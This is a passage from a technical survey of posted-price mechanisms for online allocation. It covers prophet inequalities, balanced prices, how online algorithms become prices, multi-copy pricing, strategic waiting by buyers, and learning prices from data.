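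The seller sets the price of each item at half its expected share of the optimal welfare. These prices are static and the same for every buyer. If item j has price pⱼ and sells with probability qⱼ, the seller earns qⱼpⱼ from it on average.

The proof bounds a buyer's surplus by replacing the other buyers with imaginary competitors, drawn afresh from the same distributions, and computing the optimal allocation among her and them. She could buy the items this allocation gives her that are still available and worth more than their price. She picks the best set for herself, so she gains at least as much as she would from those items. Item j is still available with probability at least 1 − qⱼ, and this depends on the real buyers who came before her, not on her own valuation or the imaginary competitors. Over all buyers, item j therefore adds at least (1 − qⱼ)pⱼ to the surplus. Counting revenue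 as well, each item contributes at least pⱼ to welfare, and the prices add up to half the expected optimum.

Feldman and colleagues contrast sequential sales with a market in which the seller has to satisfy all the buyers at once. In that market, the loss for XOS buyers can grow in proportion to the number of items, even if the seller knows every valuation and may leave items unsold. When buyers arrive one at a time, a later buyer chooses from what is left.

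Prices on single items work badly if buyers need items in combination. *Prophet Inequalities Made Easy* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with d items. The first buyer wants any one item and values it at 1. The second values the full set at d and anything less at zero. If any item costs less than 1, the first buyer takes one and welfare is 1 instead of d. If every item costs more than 1, neither buyer buys anything. A slight change to the values stops a price of exactly 1 from solving the problem. With ten items, prices on single items therefore guarantee at most a tenth of the optimum.

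### Balanced prices

Dütting and colleagues noticed that many proofs of prophet inequalities depend on the same two properties of prices. Suppose first that the seller knows all the valuations. Let OPT be the optimal welfare, and let OPT(x) be the most that the remaining items can still add once buyers have taken a set of items x. Prices are (α, β)-balanced if, for every x that buyers might take,

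price of x ≥ (OPT − OPT(x)) / α,

and the price of anything that buyers could still take afterwards is at most β · OPT(x). The first condition makes buyers pay for a fixed share of the welfare that their purchases displace. The second keeps the remaining items affordable.

Multiply all prices by a factor δ and let x be everything that buyers end up taking. Revenue is then at least (δ/α)(OPT − OPT(x)). The buyers could also have taken the best allocation of the items that were left over, so their surplus is at least (1 − δβ) · OPT(x). The two fractions δ/α and 1 − δβ are equal when δ = α/(1 + αβ), and welfare is then at least

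OPT / (1 + αβ).

When valuations are random, the seller averages the balanced prices over all possible valuations and multiplies by the same δ. Dütting and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds, with the expected optimum in place of OPT. For one item, the highest value is a (1, 1)-balanced price. Averaging it and multiplying by 1/2 gives the price used above, which guarantees half the expected optimum.

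The method gives new results for constraints other than one buyer per item. When buyers need different amounts of a shared capacity, such as space on a lorry, static prices secure about a third of the optimum if nobody needs more than half the capacity, and about a fifth otherwise. In some problems, prices have to change after every sale. For instance, if the network links sold must not form a loop, the balanced price of a link is how much selling it reduces the best total value of the links that can still be added.

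### What carries over from smoothness

The argument for balanced prices resembles smoothness, the standard method for bounding the price of anarchy in auctions. In a first-price auction for one item, the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. Suppose the bidder who values the item most, at v, considers bidding v/2. If nobody else bids that much, she wins and gains v/2. Otherwise, revenue is already at least v/2. In equilibrium she gains at least as much as this bid would bring her, so her surplus plus the revenue is at least v/2. Welfare is at least this sum, so the auction achieves at least half the optimal welfare.

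Smoothness generalises this argument. An auction is (λ, μ)-smooth if each bidder has a possible bid such that, whatever the current bids are, the utilities bidders would get by each switching alone add up to at least λ · OPT − μ · revenue. Every equilibrium then has welfare of at least λ/max(1, μ) times the optimum. The proofs for posted prices also divide welfare into revenue and surplus, and bound surplus by considering another choice the buyer could have made.

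Dütting and colleagues show that many smooth auctions have posted-price counterparts with similar guarantees. As with smooth auctions, guarantees for simple problems can be combined into guarantees for complex ones. For example, because prices for a single item can be (1, 1)-balanced, so can prices for many items and XOS buyers, which gives the guarantee of 1/2.

A smoothness proof does not carry over directly to posted prices, because it compares every bidder's alternative with the same fixed set of bids. Under posted prices, buyers choose at different times, and earlier purchases determine which alternatives remain. Balanced prices therefore have to stay in proportion to the value of what is left after every possible set of purchases.

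The method also works for RANKING. *Online Bipartite Matching via Smoothness* (2022) reverses the roles, with buyers present from the start and items arriving one at a time. Each item goes to the highest bidder among the remaining buyers who want it, and a bound on the resulting revenue leads to RANKING's guarantee.

### Turning any online algorithm into prices

Balanced prices have to be found separately for each problem. Dütting and colleagues asked whether posted prices can achieve every prophet inequality, and Banihashem and colleagues proved that they can. Given any online algorithm for buyers whose values come from known, independent distributions, they construct prices that yield at least the same expected welfare.

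Suppose a buyer's value for an item is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and an algorithm sells it to her with probability 1/2 regardless of her value. This adds 1.25 to expected welfare. A price of 2.5 also sells the item with probability 1/2, but only if her value is 3 or 4, and adds 1.75. The item is equally likely to remain for later buyers in both cases, so using the price does not make them worse off.

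The general construction works in the same way. Given what earlier buyers received, the seller computes the probability with which the algorithm would give the next buyer each possible outcome. The seller keeps these probabilities but matches outcomes to valuations so that the buyer's expected value is as high as possible. This is a standard optimisation problem known as optimal transport. In the best matching, no group of valuations could gain in total by exchanging outcomes in a cycle, so it passes the cycle test for prices. The solution to the dual problem gives a price π(x) for each outcome x and a surplus ψ(v) for each valuation v, with

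ψ(v) + π(x) ≥ v(x),

and equality whenever the matching gives x to v. Every buyer therefore gets an outcome that is best for her at these prices. Repeating this for each buyer preserves the probability of every complete sequence of outcomes, so any constraint that the algorithm satisfied still holds.

The seller needs a lot of information and flexibility for this. The prices depend on the distribution of the arriving buyer's values and on what all earlier buyers received, so two people may see different prices for the same thing. If several outcomes tie, the buyer may have to choose among them with particular probabilities, although continuous distributions avoid this. Each complete outcome also has its own price, so with 20 items a buyer faces prices for more than a million possible bundles. Banihashem and colleagues show how to compute approximate prices from samples, but the running time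 grows with the number of outcomes.

The theorem doesn't contradict the gap between prices and central algorithms for unrelated machines. That gap concerns the makespan in the worst case, whereas the theorem concerns the expected sum of the agents' values. Suppose two kinds of job are equally likely:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short job | 0 | 0.01 |
| Long job | 1 | 1.02 |

If machine 1 already has a long queue, a central algorithm may send a short job to machine 1 and a long job to machine 2. Each machine then gets the next job with probability 1/2. The construction preserves these probabilities but sends the long job to machine 1 and the short job to machine 2, because this lowers the sum of the two processing times from 1.02 to 1.01. The last job may then finish much later, because the long jobs join the queue on machine 1.

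In parking, by contrast, the designer does care about a sum, the total walking distance. Adding a constant to every value turns walking distances into benefits without changing the construction. Prices can therefore match the expected total walk of any online parking algorithm if the town knows the distribution of each driver's destination and the destinations are independent. The number of bundles is not a problem because each driver needs only one space.

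The theorem also settled an open question about subadditive buyers, who value two sets together at no more than the sum of their separate values. This condition is weaker than XOS. Correa and Cristi showed in 2023 that some online algorithm achieves 1/6 of the expected optimum for such buyers. They also found personalised bundle prices with the same guarantee when buyers arrive in a fixed order that the seller knows, but they left open whether posted prices could implement their algorithm. Banihashem and colleagues' construction turns that algorithm into prices with at least the same expected welfare. *Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves almost the same fraction.

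Cristi and Zhang (2026) report in *The Optimal Competitive Ratio for Subadditive Online Combinatorial Auctions is Less Than 1/2* that the best possible fraction for subadditive buyers is at least 1/4. They also construct an example with four buyers in which every online algorithm gets less than 1/2, although 1/2 is always achievable with up to three buyers. Both bounds also apply to personalised prices on bundles, since these can match any online algorithm. According to *Multi-Unit Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities*, nobody has found prices on single items that guarantee a constant fraction for subadditive buyers.

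### Several copies of each item

The two-buyer example that limits the guarantee to 1/2 depends on the seller having only one item. If the seller has k identical copies, demand becomes more predictable as k grows. Dynamic prices guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/√(k+3) of the expected optimum, or about 90 percent with 100 copies. A static price also approaches the full optimum as k grows, but slightly more slowly.

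When a seller offers many different items, buyers who find one sold out may switch to another, which makes demand harder to predict. *Multi-Unit Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* handles this for XOS buyers by raising each item's price as its copies sell. For example, if an item has two copies that together contribute 2 to the expected optimum, the seller charges 0.444 for the first and 0.667 for the second.

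| Copies sold | Revenue | Surplus the buyers could have had | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 − 2 · 0.444 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 2 − 2 · 0.667 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.444 + 0.667 | 0 | 1.11 |

However many copies sell, the total is at least 1.11, or 56 percent of the optimum. With k copies, each price is (k + 1)/k times the previous one, and the guarantee is

1 − (k/(k + 1))^k.

The guarantee is 61 percent for ten copies and approaches 1 − 1/e as the number of copies, k, grows. In the same limit, the price after a fraction z of the copies has sold approaches e^(z−1) times the average value of a copy. Eden and colleagues draw their random prices for RANKING from the same curve. To set these prices, the seller only needs to estimate how much each item contributes to the optimal welfare.

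Setting a different price for every copy may be impractical. *How Many Prices Suffice?* studies how much the seller can achieve with fewer prices, mainly for buyers who each want one item. With a single price per item, the best guarantee is 1/2, however many copies there are.

The example behind this result is like a festival with many shows. A large crowd is willing to pay slightly more than 1 for the main show, and each person also likes a random selection of the others. Very rarely, an enthusiast values the main show enormously. Few people buy tickets for the main show while cheap tickets for the others remain, but demand for it jumps once enough of the cheap tickets have sold. Depending on the order of arrival, a fixed price for the main show therefore leaves most of its seats empty or lets the crowd fill them before the enthusiast arrives. Either outcome loses about half the welfare.

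The number of different shows in this example grows exponentially with k. With m different items, static prices lose at most a fraction of order √(log m / k), so a cinema with ten films and thousands of seats for each could come close to the optimum with one price per film. The bound of 1/2 matters for sellers with a very large number of different items and few copies of each.

A second price per item already makes a large difference. The seller offers some copies at a lower price and the rest at a higher one, and chooses at random between two such schedules before sales begin. As the number of copies grows, this guarantees 9/13 of the optimum, or about 69 percent. With r prices per item, the guarantee approaches

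1 / (1 + (r/(r + 1))^r),

which is 70 percent for three prices and 73 percent for very many. The table compares the guarantees for a large number of copies.

| Prices | Buyers | Guarantee | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| one per item | XOS | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| two per item | one item each | 0.692 | 0.828 |
| many per item, rising with its sales | one item each | 0.731 | 0.828 |
| many per item, rising with its sales | XOS | 0.632 | 0.828 |
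| fully dynamic | XOS | approaches 1 | 1 |

The upper limit of 0.828, or 2√2 − 2, applies even if every copy has its own random price. In the example that proves it, the seller has to keep some copies for late buyers with high values under one order of arrival, but sell them to buyers with low values under another. The seller cannot tell which order is under way from the number of copies sold. Fully dynamic prices avoid the problem because they also depend on who has just arrived and how much of every other item is left.

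## What the guarantees assume about agents and information

### Agents who can wait

The pricing results for parking, servers and task systems assume that each agent chooses as soon as she arrives. If she can wait, a falling price gives her a reason to. In the earlier task system with two states, the price of state 2 fell by 4 after the first two agents each incurred a cost of 3 in state 1. Either of them could have cut her total to zero by letting others go first, but the price never falls if everyone waits.

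Random prices are easy to exploit in the same way. Under harmonic pricing, the parking authority draws new prices before each car arrives. Suppose there is one block of occupied spaces, and parking on the cheaper side of it always costs nothing. A driver who loses nothing by circling, and whom the authority treats as a new arrival each time, can circle until the nearer side costs nothing. Everyone then parks as they would without prices, and the total walk can again be exponentially longer than necessary. If the authority keeps its prices until another space fills, a driver who waits at least risks losing the space she wants.

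Cohen and colleagues suggest committing to prices in advance and slowing their rate of change. For example, the prices an agent sees could depend on earlier agents' choices, excluding the most recent ones. They leave open how much this would worsen the price of anarchy.

The market with Alice, Bob and Carl shows that the loss can be large. Alice wants a or b, Bob wants b or c, and Carl wants c or a. Changing the prices after the first sale always achieves the optimum of 3. But suppose the seller must announce the second buyer's prices before the first buyer chooses. If a is the cheapest item at the start, either Alice or Carl may arrive first and take it. If Bob comes next, reaching the optimum requires him to take b if Alice took a, leaving c for Carl, and to take c if Carl took a, leaving b for Alice. Prices announced before the first sale cannot make Bob do both, and the same problem arises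 whichever item is cheapest. Committing to prices one buyer ahead therefore lowers the guarantee from 1 to 2/3, which static prices also achieve.

Friedman and Parkes (2003), in *Pricing WiFi at Starbucks*, studied how to get agents to report their arrival times truthfully. In their main example, a café has a limited number of wireless connections, and a customer who finds the price too high may wait for it to drop. She can pretend to have arrived later than she did, but not earlier.

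A fixed price removes the reason to wait. Friedman and Parkes studied a café with one internet connection, where customers come and go at random and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculated that the best fixed price gives a total value 3 to 10 percent below what the café could achieve by always connecting whoever values it most. Prices that never fall also remove the reason to wait. Lavi and Nisan's auctions use such prices, and so does a seller who raises the price as a fixed stock runs down. Friedman and Parkes consider ever-rising prices unreasonable for a service that runs indefinitely. If the price depends on how many customers are in the café, people may wait for someone to leave, or even for someone else to arrive.

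*Online Mechanisms* (Parkes, 2007) shows how a buyer in an auction can pay less by waiting to bid. A seller can make one ice cream an hour. Buyers 1 and 2 are there for two hours and value an ice cream at 100 and 80. Buyer 3 is there only for the second hour and values one at 60. Each hour, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If everyone bids their true value on arrival, buyer 1 wins in the first hour and pays 80. If buyer 1 instead waits until the second hour to bid, buyer 2 gets the first ice cream for nothing and buyer 1 gets the second for 60.

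Parkes removes this incentive by charging each winner the lowest bid that would have won her an ice cream at any time during her stay. Buyers 1 and 2 then pay 60 each, but they learn the price only when they leave, so it is not a posted price. The auction achieves at least half the best possible total value. No truthful deterministic auction can guarantee more, whereas an online algorithm given the true values can guarantee about 62 percent.

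These results assume that buyers cannot claim to be staying longer than they are. If they can, no truthful deterministic auction guarantees any fixed fraction. The seller cannot give patient buyers a better price, because hurried ones would claim to be patient. The seller also cannot make a patient winner wait, because buyers with far higher values might arrive and displace her, so she would do better by claiming to be in a hurry. The seller must therefore serve patient winners immediately. If a hundred patient buyers arrive together and Jane has a hundred hours, only one of them gets an ice cream.

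*Bandits with Movement Costs and Adaptive Pricing* (2017) studies a seller who commits to prices several days ahead. Each buyer will wait up to a certain number of days and buys at the lowest price in that period if it does not exceed her value. The seller wants to earn nearly as much as the best fixed price would have earned. With more than two possible prices, the worst-case shortfall after T buyers is at least of order T^(2/3). Changing prices is expensive because a discount on one day also goes to patient buyers who arrived earlier and would have paid more.

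### When later arrivals raise earlier agents' costs

In Feldman and colleagues' model, later jobs cannot delay earlier ones. If a machine instead divides its time equally among its jobs, a job owner's best choice depends on who arrives later.

Suppose a job takes 2 hours on machine 1 or 3 hours on machine 2. Immediately afterwards, a second job may arrive that takes 2 hours on machine 1 or 10 on machine 2, so its owner will choose machine 1 whichever machine the first job uses. If both jobs share machine 1, they finish after 4 hours. The first owner will accept a surcharge of up to 1 for machine 1 if she expects no second job, but will demand a discount of at least 1 if she expects one. The designer can't predict her response to a price without knowing what she believes.

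Game theorists often assume that everyone knows who will arrive, in what order and with what costs. The last agent takes her best option. The agent before her works out how the last one would respond to each possible choice and chooses accordingly, and so on back to the first agent. The result is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium. *The Curse of Simultaneity* (Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) defines the sequential price of anarchy as the ratio between the worst such equilibrium and the optimum.

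Foresight can help agents coordinate. Suppose n users choose between a machine that costs slightly more than 1 and one that costs n, and the users of a machine share its cost equally. If they choose simultaneously, there is a Nash equilibrium in which everyone uses the expensive machine. Each pays 1, and anyone who switched alone would pay slightly more. If they choose in turn, the early users can take the cheap machine because they expect the others to follow. For cost-sharing problems of this kind, Paes Leme and colleagues proved that choosing in turn lowers the price of anarchy from n to at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With 100 users, it falls from 100 to at most about 5.2.

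Foresight can also do harm. Paes Leme and colleagues showed that when n jobs share m unrelated machines, the worst-case sequential price of anarchy is at least n and at most of order m · 2ⁿ. *Sequential Solutions in Machine Scheduling Games* (Giessler, Mamageishvili and colleagues, 2016) cites a later lower bound exponential in √n and proves that the ratio can grow in proportion to n with only two machines. By contrast, if two free machines run jobs in order of arrival, the makespan is at most twice the optimum, however many jobs there are.

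In one example from Giessler and colleagues, five jobs could all finish by time 1, but the makespan in equilibrium is almost 4. A job's owner may choose a machine that is slow for her because later owners will then avoid it. Giessler and colleagues also consider an authority that cannot set prices but can decide who chooses next after seeing the earlier choices. With two machines, it can always achieve the optimal makespan, but with three it sometimes cannot get below 1.5 times the optimum.

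Auctions show the same contrast. When a seller auctions items one after another to the highest bidder, the price of anarchy is at most 2 if each bidder wants one item, according to *Sequential Auctions and Externalities* (2011). If bidders want several items and value each additional one less, the price of anarchy has no upper limit in sequential auctions but is at most 2 when the seller auctions all the items simultaneously.

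It is also doubtful whether agents could find these equilibria. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that computing one for unrelated machines is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory.

### What a unit of money is worth

To compare parking spaces, a driver needs an exchange rate between fees and walking distance. The theory assumes that this rate is the same for everyone and that the designer knows it. If drivers weigh money k times as heavily as the designer expects, a surcharge affects their choices as if it were k times as large. Suppose the free spaces are at 0 and 10 metres, and the designer adds a surcharge to space 0 meant to equal 3 metres of walking. Drivers below position 3.5 should then choose space 0, and those above it space 10. If they weigh money twice as heavily as expected, the surcharge counts as 6 metres and the dividing point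 moves to 2.

The same mistake can delay jobs on machines. If two empty machines have speeds 1 and 2, and the fast one has a price of 3, jobs of up to size 6 should go to the slow one. If owners weigh money twice as heavily, jobs of up to size 12 go there, and the largest finishes at time 12 instead of at time 6 on the fast machine.

Harmonic parking prices are especially sensitive. Suppose every space between 0 and 10 is occupied, and the authority draws the surcharge on space 0 uniformly between −10 and 10.

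| Drivers' weight on money, compared with the authority's estimate | Driver heading for 1 takes space 0 | Driver heading for 0 takes space 0 |
|---|---|---|
| half | 100% | 100% |
| equal | 90% | 100% |
| double | 70% | 75% |

If the true weight is double the estimate, a driver whose destination is free parks elsewhere with probability 1/4 and walks 10 metres. The optimal total walking distance may then be zero, so the price of anarchy is unbounded.

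If the true weight is half the estimate, drivers always take the nearer space when the other is at least three times as far away. An adversary can then use a version of the ten-car example in which each new space to the right is a third as far away as the free space on the left. The total walk is 2 · (4/3)^(n−1) − 1 times the optimum, or about 26 times for ten cars and 470 for twenty. Overestimating how much drivers mind paying therefore makes this ratio grow exponentially again, and underestimating it can remove the guarantee altogether.

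Drivers also differ in the rate at which they trade walking distance for money. The cycle test for prices would still apply if one converted each driver's distances into money at her own rate, but the authority doesn't know these rates, and it wants to minimise metres walked. The results on selling goods avoid this difficulty because values there are already in money.

### Agents who choose imperfectly

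Small mistakes by agents do limited harm in task systems. Suppose each agent chooses a state whose total cost, including the price, is within δ of the lowest, and the price setter can see the past tasks in full. The proof for the traversal prices uses the optimality of the agent's choice at most twice per task, so each mistake adds at most 2δ to the bound.

*The Quality of Equilibria for Set Packing Games* (2017) considers larger mistakes in games where later players cannot affect what earlier ones receive. If each player, on her turn, gets at least 1/α of the best value still available to her, the total value is at least 1/(α + 1) of the optimum. This guarantees half the optimum when every player chooses perfectly (α = 1) and a third when each gets at least half of the best value available to her (α = 2).

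When there are many items, even a careful buyer may be unable to find her best bundle. If her valuation is submodular, meaning that an item adds less value to a larger set, finding the best bundle at given prices is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can always do it. One posted-price mechanism for m items guarantees welfare within a factor of order (log log m)³ of the optimum, but its proof assumes that buyers solve this problem.

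*Implementation in Advised Strategies* (Cai, Thomas and Weinberg, 2019) replaces this assumption with a weaker one. An efficient algorithm advises the buyer which set to choose. She may choose another set, but only one she likes at least as much at the posted prices.

Computing advice that guarantees the buyer a fixed fraction of her best possible gain is also NP-hard. Her gain is value minus price, so a small error in estimating the value can eliminate it. Cai and colleagues therefore require only that the advice secure at least half the gain she could have made if all prices were twice as high. If she could gain 10 at doubled prices, the advised set must give her at least 5 at the actual prices. A simple greedy algorithm finds such a set, and a slightly modified version of the mechanism loses at most another factor of 2.

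### What the price setter has to know

The known pricing schemes need very different amounts of information.

| Scheme | Known in advance | Observed along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Task systems | distances between states | each chosen state and the processing cost there |
| Servers on a line | the servers' starting positions | where the servers go |
| Harmonic parking prices | positions of the spaces | which spaces are free |
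| Parking on any line with ratio log n | positions of the spaces | every driver's destination |
| Machines with different speeds | the speeds | the size of each job |
| Set cover | the sets and their costs | which element each buyer represents |
| Matching markets | every buyer's values | who bought which item |

Cohen and colleagues expect a trade-off between the observable history and the price of anarchy.

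The market with Alice, Bob and Carl is a simple case of this trade-off. Suppose the seller sees that item a has sold but not whether Alice or Carl bought it. As before, Bob must take b in one case and c in the other, but the seller cannot tell which. Hiding the buyers' identities therefore lowers the guarantee of deterministic prices from 1 to 2/3. Bender, Desai and colleagues knew of no problem for which hiding identities had been proved to make good pricing harder. This market is such a problem, although its seller knows all the valuations in advance, unlike the price setter in set cover.

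### Learning the prices

When buyers are drawn from distributions the seller does not know, the seller can try to learn prices from data. Teng and Wang distinguish between samples, which reveal a buyer's full valuation, and pricing queries, which reveal only what she buys at given prices. With enough samples, the seller can find static prices that achieve a fraction 1 − ε of the optimal welfare, and the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of buyers. The result requires that ties have probability zero and that the supply of each item is at least of order 1/ε², times logarithmic factors.

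Pricing queries may not be enough to find good static prices. Suppose there are 100 tickets. Fifty buyers value a ticket at 1, and another hundred have values in a very narrow band around 0.6, but the seller does not know where the band is. The best fixed price lies inside the band, where about half of the hundred buy. The narrower the band, the more queries the seller needs to find it. With a random price that is equally likely to be slightly above or slightly below the band, about half of these buyers still buy on average, and the seller does not need to find a price inside it.

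Teng and Wang therefore let the seller learn a list of price combinations, which takes n rounds for n buyers. In each round, the seller quotes the same prices to one new buyer from each distribution, then adjusts each item's price according to how far demand was above or below a target. In the actual sale, every buyer faces a combination drawn at random from the list. With large enough supplies, this again achieves a fraction 1 − ε of the optimal welfare, and the prices do not depend on who the buyer is or when she arrives. An earlier method by Ghuge, Singla and Wang needs only one sample from each distribution, but the seller must know the order of arrival.

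Without distributional assumptions about buyers, a seller can still try to do nearly as well as the best policy in a given collection of pricing policies. The shortfall from that best policy is called regret. *Stateful Posted Pricing with Vanishing Regret via Dynamic Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Emek, Lavi and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for a seller with limited stock, where each policy sets prices based on the remaining stock. The seller cannot simply switch to the policy that has done best so far, because following it from the start would have left a different stock. In more general decision problems, an early mistake can cut off all later rewards, so regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

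With limited stock, the seller can recover from such differences. If each buyer values a set at the sum of her values for the best few items in it, and each buyer's value is below 1, the seller can use random prices to imitate any policy from a different starting stock and lose revenue of at most order √(CWT). Here C is the largest number of copies of an item, W is the largest number of items on sale at once, and T is the number of buyers. With 10 copies, 4 items and a million buyers, √(CWT) is about 6,300, less than 1 percent of the highest conceivable revenue. Deterministic prices cannot always keep this loss small.

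Emek and colleagues use this to achieve regret that grows more slowly than T, and the same techniques work for welfare. Low regret does not guarantee a good price of anarchy, because every policy in the collection may be poor. The result also assumes that buyers reveal their full valuations after each sale and ignore future prices.

A buyer who expects to return has a reason to mislead the seller by refusing a price she would pay, since she may then get a lower one next time. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) cites a result by Amin and colleagues that the seller's regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, only if the buyer values future gains less than present ones. For such buyers, the paper gives an algorithm that discourages false refusals and keeps regret within a factor of order log T of the lower bound.

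Buyers may also manipulate the personal data on which a seller bases prices. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2023) assumes that this manipulation is costly to them. A seller who ignores it has regret at least proportional to T, while one who knows its cost and accounts for the manipulation can reduce the regret to order √T.
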